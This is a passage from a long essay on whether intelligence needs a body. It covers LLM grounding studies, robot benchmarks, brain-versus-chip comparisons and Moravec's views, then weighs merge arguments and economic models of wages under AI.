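Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, came close to testing this. They trained a small OpenAI model further on human ratings of sensation and movement for about 2,400 English words. They then measured how closely the distances it placed between words matched those of people, who put pasta closer to noodles than to roses. The match rose from 0.19 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect. Another copy, trained only on Dutch ratings of the senses, also improved on English words, and even its match on movement rose, from 0.11 to 0.35.

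This transfer suggests that the model had already picked up much of the relevant information from text and learned from the ratings how to report it. But a copy trained on questions and answers about the senses barely improved at giving ratings, so some of the gain may come from learning the rating task itself. Either way, the model got closer to human judgements without gaining any senses.

Newer models have a different weakness in how they describe abstract nouns. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, the best reached a correlation of 0.76 with people, compared with about 0.89 between groups of people. When asked for whatever properties came to mind for abstract nouns, no model exceeded 0.37, compared with about 0.97 between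 groups of people. Larger models did better on the ratings but not on the properties. The models listed more associated words and fewer emotions and inner states than people did, and they resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

The gap appeared on abstract words such as "justice", which counts against the view that language fully teaches abstract concepts and only concrete ones need a body. The researchers also found internal features in some open models that track sensory and social content. Strengthening those features made the models list more properties of the matching kind. The models contain this information, but they don't use it the way people do when nobody asks for it.

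Colour also shows how much information text can convey. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* describes research that recovered the layout of colour space from inside models that had encountered colours only as words. An earlier paper, *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, found that models trained on images respond to some features that a sentence implies without stating, including colour. Similarly, a person who reads that a driver stopped at a traffic light pictures a red light.

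These experiments measure how well a model predicts what people say about their experience, which is not a direct measure of intelligence. A brilliant person who had never tasted anything would probably do badly on the taste scale. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if concepts learned with and without grounding do not differ measurably, there is little basis for saying that grounding matters. The concepts do differ, so grounding matters for having concepts like ours, but the proofs suggest that it often doesn't matter for solving problems.

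### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is that reasoning takes machines much less computation than perception and movement do. Moravec (1995) recalled in *Bodies, Robots, Minds* that the reasoning programs of the 1960s performed about as well as college freshmen. When researchers then attached cameras and arms to their computers, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1995 two desk-sized computers could play chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but no robot could see and grasp the pieces as well as an average person.

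Like Brooks, he attributed the gap to evolution. Seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people do it poorly. We overlook the older skills because everyone has them, and we overestimated our reasoning because nothing else could do it better until computers arrived.

The order has largely held, although Moravec expected physical skills to develop faster. He thought robots that could handle most everyday objects would appear between 2000 and 2010, and that robots would reason like humans in the 2030s. Reasoning is ahead of that schedule, and object handling is more than fifteen years behind.

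But reasoning has not been as easy for computers as Moravec thought. He judged it from chess programs and theorem provers, which handle small amounts of tidy information. Open-ended reasoning arrived with language models, which learn from far more data. Xu and colleagues note that GPT-3's training text would take a person 20,000 years to read. Part of the paradox may therefore be due to the data available, because people have written down an enormous amount of reasoning and almost nothing about physical skills such as how hard to squeeze a paper cup.

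### Robots in 2026

Engineers now connect language models to robots, which gives a fairly clean measure of how well a mind trained without a body can control one. In November the testing company Artificial Analysis put nine models in charge of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera on its head. Each model wrote code to direct the robot, while separate software kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100 and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. An earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, scored 46.

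All nine models got full marks for steering the robot through a warehouse, and GPT-6.2 Astra played a toy piano perfectly. But none got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed five dishes. They managed to put a box on a shelf only when they pressed it between the robot's palms, because they could not reliably close the robot's fingers around things.

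The same split appears in RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks from a group of universities. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, GPT-6 Astra did very well at tasks such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but poorly at precise ones such as inserting tubes into a rack. Models built specifically for robots showed the reverse pattern. Astra briefly led the rankings, but adding a couple more precision tasks could have put another model ahead.

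Some of the difficulty comes from the software that connects the model to the robot. A group called Robocurve had Astra use real robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes and an average computing cost of $164 per attempt. Laurente-Ticong also reports that with better control software, the same model succeeded in all 10, took 4 minutes and cost $13. Even with these improvements, the system was slow and expensive for this task.

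Robots with specialised models do better at particular chores. Sunday Robotics' wheeled robot, Memo, folds laundry in homes it has never entered with 99.1 percent success, according to News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026). If that rate applies to each garment and failures are independent, about a quarter of thirty-item loads would include a mistake. Sunday does not yet consider Memo reliable at vacuuming, fastening zips or making coffee. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* describes a test in which Figure's humanoids tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, and completed the whole task 56 percent of the time.

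| Test | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Memo | Folding laundry in unfamiliar homes | 99.1% |
| Figure's Helix 2.5 | Three chores in 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Ten household and industrial tasks in simulation | 61% |
| Best system on RLBench | Manipulation tasks in simulation | 89.4% |
| Best system on BEHAVIOR-1K | 1,000 household activities | 12.4% |

The two benchmark figures at the bottom come from Stanford University's AI Index for 2026. ZDNet Korea's *똑똑한 휴머노이드 로봇, 가사노동은 초보…"집안 일 성공률 12%* (2026) reports that the RLBench figure was 48 percent in 2022, and presents 12 percent as the success rate in real homes. Bug's *Humanoidni roboti ne uspijevaju dovršiti skoro 90 posto kućanskih zadataka* traces that number to BEHAVIOR-1K, which is also a simulation, though a more realistic one. The wide spread in the table reflects the choice of tasks as much as the robots' abilities.

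Bodies are no longer the main obstacle. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record, according to Fung's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026). Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) gives the time as 8.86 seconds. Fung, who lectures in robotics, points out that a track is predictable, while a T-shirt changes shape whenever someone picks up a corner. The best robot hands now match or surpass the dexterity of human hands, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, but it is much easier to build a robot that can do a task once than one that can do it hundreds of times a day for years.

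Figure's test also shows that machines can get the missing skill from recorded human behaviour. The model trained with the company's dataset of such recordings completed 56 percent of the tasks, while an otherwise comparable model trained without it completed only 9 percent. Memo learned its basic skills from people wearing gloves fitted with sensors. Dreyfus was right that skilled people know things they cannot put into words, but engineers can record some of that knowledge as movement and train a machine on it.

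### Is the experience second-hand?

Defenders of embodied cognition have a good answer to the proofs. A language model learned everything it knows about horses, kitchens or geometry from text that people with bodies wrote. On this view, the models show only that a system without a body can use what people learned through their bodies, much as a reader can learn about the sea from sailors.

In *Language writ large*, Harnad (2025) applies his grounding problem to language models and argues that grounding through words depends on direct grounding through the senses. He distinguishes a verbal Turing test, which requires a machine to converse as a person does, from a robotic one, which also requires it to do everything a person can do in the physical world. A language model attempts only the verbal test. Harnad denies that ChatGPT understands what it writes, partly because he thinks understanding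 feels like something, and none of the tests in this section measures that feeling. But he is surprised by how well it does without understanding, and suggests that language in very large quantities has regularities of its own that guide a model's output.

*The body in language, the language beyond the body* argues that language models use information that people have already put into text, and that engineers have reversed the human order of development by building the symbols first. A model trained only on text cannot tell whether anyone in a video is kicking a ball. It needs a connection to a vision system before it can begin to relate the phrase "kicking a ball" to the world.

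The objection is right about where the knowledge came from. But the claim that a mind needs a body to become intelligent is about the learner, and a model that learns from other people's experience still has no body. People also learn most of what they know from others. Someone who has never left Norway can know a great deal about deserts, and the studies of blindness found that blind people can likewise know a great deal about colour. A model trained only on text has no senses at all, so it depends on second-hand learning more completely than any person could.

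Pressing the objection hard also weakens it. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, observe that if language already encodes rich sensory information, the boundary between linguistic and embodied knowledge blurs. If text can pass on some of what bodies have learned, a learner can acquire that part without a body. The models fail on knowledge that text conveys badly, such as how to grip a plate.

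The idea that AI systems borrow their knowledge from people with bodies explains the Riemann proof less well than it explains a model's knowledge of horses. Mathematicians with bodies wrote the papers Claude learned from, but none of them had written the proof. Engineers can also now add a body after they build the model. OpenAI did not design Astra for the physical world, but according to Hindustan Times, it can teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge when engineers connect it to a robotic arm and give it video from the robot's point of view.

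A decisive test would need a system that became generally intelligent without any human text, images or recorded movement. Programs have learned chess without such data, but nobody has done the same for general intelligence.

### What happens to the four claims

Without that test, the AI results do not count against the claim that intelligence needed bodies to evolve. That claim may well be true, since every language model learned from humans, who have bodies.

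The evidence is strongest against the developmental claim, that intelligence needs a body to develop. A system that never had a body can do original mathematics at the highest level, which refutes the claim for abstract intellectual work. If real intelligence includes physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher, the claim survives for now. But it is weaker than it was, because models that learned from text and images already control robots well enough to finish many physical tasks, and they are improving quickly. It remains plausible that a body makes learning more efficient, since a child needs a tiny fraction of the text that GPT-3 did.

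The best evidence on whether a mind needs a body to stay intelligent still comes from people with locked-in syndrome. AI results don't bear on this question, because a language model has no body to lose.

The constitutive claim, that bodily processes are part of thinking itself, cannot be true of all thinking if Claude's work on the proof counts as thinking. A defender can restrict the claim to human thinking. The odd lists of properties that models produce for abstract words fit this restricted version, since people draw on feelings and inner states that the models mostly leave out, but the lists also fit other explanations, such as training that rewards predicting text. Still, the restricted version is the one that matters to anyone who hopes to move a human mind out of its body and have it go on thinking as before.

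## Would biological brains and bodies become obsolete?

AI systems already do some kinds of thinking better than any human, without a living body. Moravec made the broader claim that biological brains and bodies will become obsolete. "Obsolete" could mean that brains are slower than machines, that people cannot compete with machines in markets, that people cannot survive alongside them, or that human life has lost its value. Physics bears most directly on speed, where the gap between brains and machines is enormous.

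### Neurons and chips

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints a list from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres per second, while optical links can carry them at close to the speed of light, 300 million metres per second.

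Signal speed also limits the size of a thinking system. If any two parts must be able to exchange signals, there and back, within a hundredth of a second, a brain could be no more than about 60 centimetres across, while an electronic system could be about a thousand kilometres across.

These ratios exaggerate the difference in thinking speed. One tick of a chip advances a small piece of arithmetic, whereas a neuron combines signals from thousands of others before it fires, and billions of neurons work at once. A fairer comparison uses the number of arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to do everything a brain can do. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* and based his estimate mainly on counting signals. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between them. If each neuron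 fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Allowing one to a hundred operations per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

That range covers a factor of ten thousand because nobody knows how much of the detail inside a neuron matters to thinking. Carlsmith judged 10¹⁵ more likely than not to be enough, and saw a less than 10 percent chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. He also revisited Moravec's method of scaling up from the retina to the whole brain. Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, which implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain. But the retina also anticipates movement and adapts to changing light, and scaling up from neural networks that predict its output more accurately gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

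Computers have already reached Carlsmith's main range. By his figures, a $10,000 chip could perform up to 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2020, and the Fugaku supercomputer about 4 × 10¹⁷. He stressed that creating the right software might be much harder than building the hardware.

Estimates of the brain's memory differ even more. Bostrom cites an estimate of a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. *Evolution of the human brain* gives 1.25 terabytes, ten thousand times as much. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, multiplied 10¹⁴ synapses by about 5 bits each to get an upper bound of roughly 50 terabytes, which they consider a vast overestimate.

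That bound assumes that synapses hold our memories. Cook (2026) doubts this in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*. He points out that most of the tiny spines that mark synaptic connections in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, last about two weeks, while memories can last for decades. He suggests instead that clusters of molecules around DNA store memories, but acknowledges that this is speculative.

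| Measure | Human brain | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | up to about 200 per second | about 2 billion per second |
| Signal speed | up to 120 m/s | up to 300 million m/s |
| Greatest width for a 10-millisecond round trip | about 60 cm | about 1,000 km |
| Operations per second | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, estimated | 4 × 10¹⁷ (Fugaku, 2020) |
| Long-term storage | 125 megabytes to 50 terabytes, estimated | grows with the hardware |
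| Items in working memory | four or five | no fixed limit |
| Working life | decades | indefinite, if someone replaces worn parts |

### A year in half a minute

A mind that ran a million times faster than ours would live through a subjective year in about 31 seconds. Moravec imagined one that lives a year in a single second, about 31.5 million times faster than we do. The outside world would seem to slow down by the same factor. To the mind running a million times faster, a person asking a ten-second question would seem to take nearly four months.

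Present hardware could not run a brain-like design a million times faster than a brain. On Carlsmith's middle estimate, that would take 10²¹ operations per second, or about ten million of the 2020 chips, packed very close together. Light travels only 2.5 million times faster than a signal in the fastest nerve fibre, so a machine with the brain's layout could run that fast only if it were at most 2.5 times as wide as a brain, or about 40 centimetres. Moravec's mind, which would do a year of thinking every second, would have to be little more than a centimetre across.

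A thousandfold speed-up looks far more practical. It would take about ten thousand of those chips, which could be a few hundred metres apart, so the machine would fit in a data centre. A mind running on it would experience a year in under nine hours. The size limits apply only to brain-like wiring, in which distant regions depend on fast signals from one another. An AI with another design could tolerate longer delays. Speed alone would still give only what Vinge called weak superhumanity, as in his example of a sped-up dog.

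### Copying, pausing and editing

Software has advantages that living brains lack. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes the ability to reproduce quickly and exactly, when hardware is available, as one of the most basic features of software. A copied program keeps everything the original learned, while a human baby starts with none of its parents' knowledge. Engineers can also pause a program and restart it later. Moravec thought that a mind stored for a thousand years would feel as if no time had passed.

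In the long run, the most important advantage of digital minds over biological ones may be that they are easier to edit. An engineer can change one part of a program, test it and restore the old version if the change does harm. Bostrom gives the example of adding neurons to one area of a whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's causal dynamics. Sotala, in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, adds that a digital mind might alter its own motives.

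Some of these advantages belong to AI systems more than to uploaded people. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program pooling their memories every hour, but that requires memories in a standard format. He expects that the first whole brain emulations would not swap memories as easily. Someone who uploaded could be copied and sped up but might still have to learn a language by studying it. Someone who added an implant to a living brain would gain none of these advantages for the living part.

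### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimated how quickly people think by measuring what they do. They asked how many different actions a person could take in the next second, ignored variations that made no difference to the task, and expressed the result in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options.

A very fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is predictable enough that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist handles about 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when the letters are random, though their fingers can move just as fast.

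To separate perception from movement, Zheng and Meister used a contest in which players study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The record holder, Tommy Cherry, studied his for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. Memory champions took in information at similar rates. One memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes (4.9 bits per second), and another a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds (17.7 bits per second).

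The full list ranges from about 5 to 50 bits per second, with reading and object recognition near the top, so "about 10" is an order-of-magnitude figure. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) reports a lower laboratory estimate of 3 to 4 bits per second for the mental process that selects what reaches awareness.

The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. In The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister calls the ratio between what the senses take in and what we use "the largest unexplained number in brain science". One possible explanation is that human thought inherited a limit of the body. The first nervous systems probably steered an animal towards food, and an animal can follow only one path at a time. This would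 explain why even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one by one.

The main criticism is that the estimate leaves out most of what a brain does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", though he found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, calculates about 465 bits per second for posture, based on fourteen groups of joints that each take one of ten positions and update ten times a second. The essay appears on the website of a brain-implant company, which has an interest in a high figure. The calculation also treats every posture as equally likely, although one posture largely predicts the next.

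Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts the low figure and explains what it leaves out. Someone solving a Rubik's Cube makes only a few decisions a second about which face to turn, while the hand, the spinal cord and the cube's mechanism handle the grip and the motion. A few spoken words can convey a lot because the listener already knows the language and the situation. Jiang adds that the brain may contain a faster stream of plans that behaviour never reveals, but this remains an open question.

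I think the estimate is about right for deliberate choices, but bit rate is a poor measure of intelligence. A grandmaster and a beginner who each pick one of 32 equally likely moves both produce 5 bits. A program that wrote 100 words of English a second would reach 500 bits per second even if its ideas were worthless. Zheng and Meister expect machines to think at thousands of bits per second, and advise people to stay out of places built for that pace.

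### Where biology still leads

The brain runs on about 20 watts, a common estimate that *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* repeats, although the paper's wider theory is speculative. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, the brain uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, but this figure could be up to a hundred times higher or lower within Carlsmith's range.

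Physicists can also compare brains and chips with the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. According to *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* (2026), the brain spends about 3 watts on computing and communication, against a theoretical minimum of 2.37 watts, while modern computers use about a billion times their minimum. *Brain activity and cognition* (2015) places brains much further from the limit, reporting that a blowfly uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit of visual information, roughly 17 million times the limit.

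The disagreement is largely about what counts as information. For the minimum power to reach 2.37 watts, the brain would have to erase about 8 × 10²⁰ bits every second, or 800,000 for each operation in Carlsmith's middle estimate. In the 2026 model, every new stretch of a neuron's voltage counts as information that replaces the old, but much of that detail may contribute nothing to thinking. By the blowfly figure, neurons are still more efficient than the best chips, but by a factor of about sixty rather than hundreds of millions.

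Even if brains used far less energy than machines, the savings might not matter much financially. A machine that used a thousand times as much power as a brain would draw 20 kilowatts, which would cost two dollars an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

Brains also seem better than AI at learning from few examples. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed 10 bits per second, day and night, for a hundred years would take in less than 4 gigabytes. GPT-3 needed 20,000 years' worth of reading. But the cones of one eye can transmit 4 gigabytes in 20 seconds, so if the brain learns from that raw stream without our noticing, children may use far more data than language models.

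Zheng and Meister doubt that the brain learns much from visual experience. They cite experiments in which growing up surrounded by vertical stripes partly rewired kittens' visual cortex. Learning that lines are mostly vertical amounts to only about two bits. But that is one very simple fact, and the calculation doesn't show that years of looking at faces and objects teach equally little.

Living tissue also repairs itself while it works. Cook notes that most proteins last for months or less, so brain cells must keep replacing their parts without losing memories. Francis Crick suggested that a protein that has been switched on could switch on each newly made copy, so the memory would outlast the molecules that store it. Chips cannot rebuild themselves this way, so technicians have to replace them when they fail.

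A small stroke in the visual cortex can destroy sight in part of the visual field, whereas an engineer can restore a damaged program completely from a backup. Biology's clearest advantage is growth. A brain builds itself out of food, following a genome that holds at most 0.8 gigabytes, while a new chip requires a factory.

### Moravec's case against the senses

Moravec (1997), in *The Senses Have no Future*, argued that senses evolved in a wild world, where noticing a faint sound could save a life, but become liabilities that need to be kept entertained in a tamer world where people mostly exchange information. He gave the example of reading a computer screen with artificial eyes and an artificial visual cortex. One machine would turn a message into a picture and another would turn it back into a message, so he thought it would be better to send the message straight to the parts of the brain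 that think. Once robots design their own successors, he wrote, biological humans can become robots themselves or "retire into obscurity".

In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) described how people might leave their bodies in stages. The first stage is a harness that controls everything the wearer sees, hears and feels, and measures every movement. It can connect the wearer to a distant robot, so that they feel present in its body, or to a computer that gives them a simulated body in a simulated place. As people aged, they could amplify their remote senses, then connect their nerves directly to the electronics and discard most of the living body, leaving a brain in a vat with a choice of rented bodies. When the brain began to fail, electronic parts could replace it bit by bit.

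Even then, Moravec did not think a human mind could do without a body. He wrote that people floating in a dark, silent sensory-deprivation tank begin to hallucinate after twelve hours as the mind searches for a signal. To stay sane, a transplanted mind would need a robot or simulation to give it consistent sensations and a sense of its own movements. Such a person might have no physical body but would never be "without the illusion of having one". He contrasted this with a chess program, which has no information about boards or opponents and which he called a mind without a body.

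Hans Moravec estimated that a brain would fit in 10¹⁵ bits and that simulating a body and its surroundings for it would take a thousand times more. AI systems would not need that simulation, and a human mind among them would be like someone in a deep-diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins. To keep up, people would simplify the simulation and then replace their inner mental processes with programs bought from the AIs. He wrote that the resulting bodiless mind might be wonderful but would no longer be human.

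Zheng and Meister's figures weaken the first part of this argument. If the eye already delivers a hundred million times more information than the mind uses, bypassing the eye would do little to speed up thinking. The slow part is deeper in the brain, and speeding it up would mean changing the mind itself, which Moravec thought would end a person's humanity. His screen example also assumes that a message can reach the thinking parts of a brain in some form other than words or pictures. Nobody has shown that this is possible, and the experiments on embodied concepts suggest people use their sensory systems when they think.

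Based on the same figures, a simulated body would probably need less computing power than he feared. People notice very little outside the centre of their gaze, so a simulation could leave out most of the detail until someone looked. Moravec himself suggested representing only what people notice. Balance and movement might need more detail, because they depend on the unconscious signals Sauerbrei described.

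His premise that the world is becoming tame holds better for office work than for housework. When robots fail to load a dishwasher, it is because plates slip and their fingers close badly. As long as food, buildings and power stations remain physical, something with senses, though not necessarily a human, will need to handle them.

### What the comparison can support

Biological brains are slower than computers at long chains of calculation, at sending signals and at copying what they have learned. Some of these gaps are close to the limits of physics, and no training will close them. Brains have advantages in energy use and upkeep, but these do not make them think faster.

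Whether slower minds could compete in markets depends on wages, ownership and law as well as hardware. A machine could be faster than a person and still cost more than the job is worth, as with the robotic arms that used $164 of computing to stand three bottles upright.

A slow species can survive alongside much faster ones. Snails do, and they die on highways because people built roads across their habitat. Moravec suggested that superminds would see our concerns as comparable to those of bacteria, yet bacteria have flourished throughout human history. But bacteria can live on things we don't want, while humans need farmland, water and energy that machines or their owners might use for something else. The danger would come from that competition and from the machines' goals.

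Measurements of speed also cannot show that human life is no longer valuable. A robot has run 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt, and people still race one another. Concluding that slower minds matter less requires the moral premise that worth depends on speed, which would also make quick-thinking people worth more than everyone else.

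## Must humans leave biology to keep a place among machines?

The argument from competition holds that minds that cannot keep up with machines will lose their place in the world, and that humans should therefore join the machines. It needs the claim about losing one's place because the speed of machines does not by itself oblige anyone to become one. Chalmers gave the argument its most careful form in his 2010 paper on the singularity.

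### Four options

Chalmers thought that humans living after a singularity would have four options. They could die out. They could live in isolation, with the machines in one world (perhaps a virtual one) and people in another. They could share a world with the machines as their inferiors. Or they could integrate, becoming superintelligent themselves by enhancing their brains, or by emulating them on computers and enhancing the emulations. He ranked the options by human self-interest and hedged at several points. Without the hedges, the argument has six premises:

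1. Machines will far surpass unaltered human minds.
2. Humans will then face extinction, isolation, inferiority or integration.
3. Extinction would be bad for humans, and isolation would blind them to progress elsewhere.
4. Inferiority may be unworkable, because the machines would run enormously faster than people, and it would in any case threaten to diminish the significance of human lives.
5. Integration on equal terms requires matching the machines' speed and capacity.
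6. In the long run, no mind with a living core can match them.

The conclusion is that humans should integrate, and that in the long run they should give up "our biological core entirely".

The first premise already holds for much of the work people do at computers, and the physics of nerve fibres supports the last. The list of options is weaker. It assumes that humanity makes a single choice, although some people could integrate while others stayed as they are. It also equates being less able with having less power. A patient knows less than the surgeon but still decides whether to have the operation, and heads of government often direct people cleverer than themselves. Machines could far exceed us in ability while humans kept the authority, if people could build machines that respected it.

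The objection to isolation is partly a matter of taste, since many people live contentedly without following the latest science. Competition for land and energy is a more serious problem, but humans who shared a world with machines as their inferiors would face it too, so most of the argument depends on the fourth premise.

The fifth premise may be true, but people who want a place in the world do not necessarily need an equal one. Chalmers allowed that inferiority might be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything else, but said he would still much prefer to be their peer. This preference is a reason to want integration, but it does not show that humans *must* integrate.

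### Altman, Kurzweil and Musk

The version best known in Silicon Valley is Altman's *The Merge* (2017). He argued that if two species both want to be dominant, they will come into conflict, so a merge that puts everyone on one team is probably the best case. Otherwise humans might turn out to be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the small program that starts a computer, loads the main system and is then no longer needed.

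This argument assumes that the machines will seek dominance. Animals compete for territory because natural selection favoured those that did, whereas engineers have some, though imperfect, influence over what an AI system pursues. Altman's idea of merging is also too broad to remove the conflict. It ranges from electrodes in the brain to close friendship with a chatbot, and a person could still compete with a chatbot friend for the same thing.

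Torres (2026) reports in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* that Altman wrote on 1 May 2026 that OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". Torres, a philosopher and critic of the AI industry, doubts this because of Altman's earlier statements. As recently as June 2025, Altman wrote that "the merge happens slowly", in an essay described in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. The two positions can fit together, since a tool that augments people is one kind of merge. But if superhuman AI can remain a tool, there is no rival species, and the 2017 argument for merging loses its premise.

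In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil argues that a mostly nonbiological civilisation would still be human, because it would grow out of ours and because humans are distinguished by their drive to exceed their limits. By that definition, humanity could survive even if everyone now alive refused to change and died, so the argument offers little to a person who hopes to be part of that civilisation. Torres quotes Kurzweil warning that someone who chooses not to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate".

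Elon Musk used Altman's bootloader metaphor before Altman did, and his tone has since changed. Arena's *The Silicon Man* recounts that in August 2014 he hoped humans were not just the bootloader for digital superintelligence, and that in April 2025 he repeated the idea without the hope. Between those two statements, according to Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI. On 5 October 2026, he called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

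*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces the post and reactions to it. Gary Marcus took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI read it similarly. Musk did not write that humans should disappear, but he measures success by how far the intelligence spreads, and by that measure the outcome would be a success whether or not any people were left.

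### Could people still earn a living?

Being inferior to machines would be unworkable if people could not support themselves, and most people support themselves by working for pay. AI's effect on their pay depends on how easily it replaces them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to AI, firms use σ percent more AI per worker.

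*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives one threshold for σ for labour's share of income and another for the wage. The wage threshold is one divided by physical capital's share of income, so if that share is a third, the threshold is 3.

| σ | Wage when AI expands | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | rises | rises |
| Between 1 and 3 | rises | falls |
| Above 3 | falls | falls |

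The middle row may describe recent history. In the United States, labour's share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, according to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). The paper estimates that further automation would lower the share again while raising average wages. Workers could therefore live comfortably on a shrinking share of a growing economy, though wages in some sectors could still fall.

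An AI that could do every job would be a perfect substitute, far above both thresholds. But the table holds the stock of buildings and machinery fixed, and AI could help build more.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, modelled an economy in which computers can do all work, given enough computing power. The amount of any task that gets done is

$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

Here L is the human labour on the task, Q is the computing power on it, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labour. Eventually computers do at least part of every task essential to growth. From then on, a worker who does such a task adds exactly as much as α extra units of computing power would. If each unit of computing power produces output worth A, the wage is Aα, where α is the value for the most computationally demanding task the worker can do. If the computers needed to do a plumber's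 work rent for $12 an hour, the plumber earns $12 an hour, however rich the economy becomes.

Some inessential work, such as hospitality or crafts, may stay entirely in human hands. It pays even less than the computing cost of replacing the worker, or firms would automate it. Labour's share of income therefore has a ceiling,

$$\text{labour share} \le \frac{H}{Q + H}$$

where Q is now all the computing power in the economy and H is the computing equivalent of all human work. Restrepo counts 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for each person, which makes H between 8 × 10²⁴ and 8 × 10²⁷ for eight billion people. He cites a 2023 estimate of 10²¹ for the world's computers. They would have to grow at least 8,000-fold, and perhaps 8 million-fold, before the ceiling came down to one half. So the collapse he predicts in labour's share could take decades after machines learn to do everything. It would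 come sooner if software could do people's jobs with far fewer operations than a brain uses.

Restrepo also proves that total wages would not fall below their level before the machines arrived. A group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. A competitive economy already arranges production as efficiently as it can, so moving them there could not raise total output. They must therefore earn at least as much outside the zone as they would inside it. The proof covers workers as a group, but someone with a rare skill loses the premium for it when machines acquire it, and the loss is sudden if computing power is plentiful.

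### When land runs short

The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would also need land and energy, and the AI economy would bid for both. Matthew Barnett built his case on this kind of scarcity in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). He used a standard formula for output,

$$Y = T L^a K^b N^c, \qquad a + b + c = 1$$

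where T is technology, L is labour (human and artificial), K is capital such as factories and railways, and N is land, which nobody can make more of. The wage is what one more worker adds, so it is proportional to T L^(a−1) K^b.

Suppose a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, and AI multiplies the workforce by a thousand. If capital stays the same, wages fall by 94 percent. If capital also grows a thousandfold, wages only halve, because land is still fixed. If technology also doubles, wages return to their original level.

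Barnett expects technology to outpace scarcity for some years, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once growth stops, wages fall towards the cost of maintaining a worker. In a human economy, that cost sets a floor, because workers who cannot eat die and labour becomes scarce again. With AI in the workforce, the floor is the cost of running the AI, which could be much lower than the cost of feeding a person.

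He guesses there is a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance that they will before 2125. The calculation about 30,000 years gives little support to either date, since he thinks we are still far from the limits of technology. The nearer date depends on AI systems multiplying faster than factories and railways can, but AI systems might also be good at building those.

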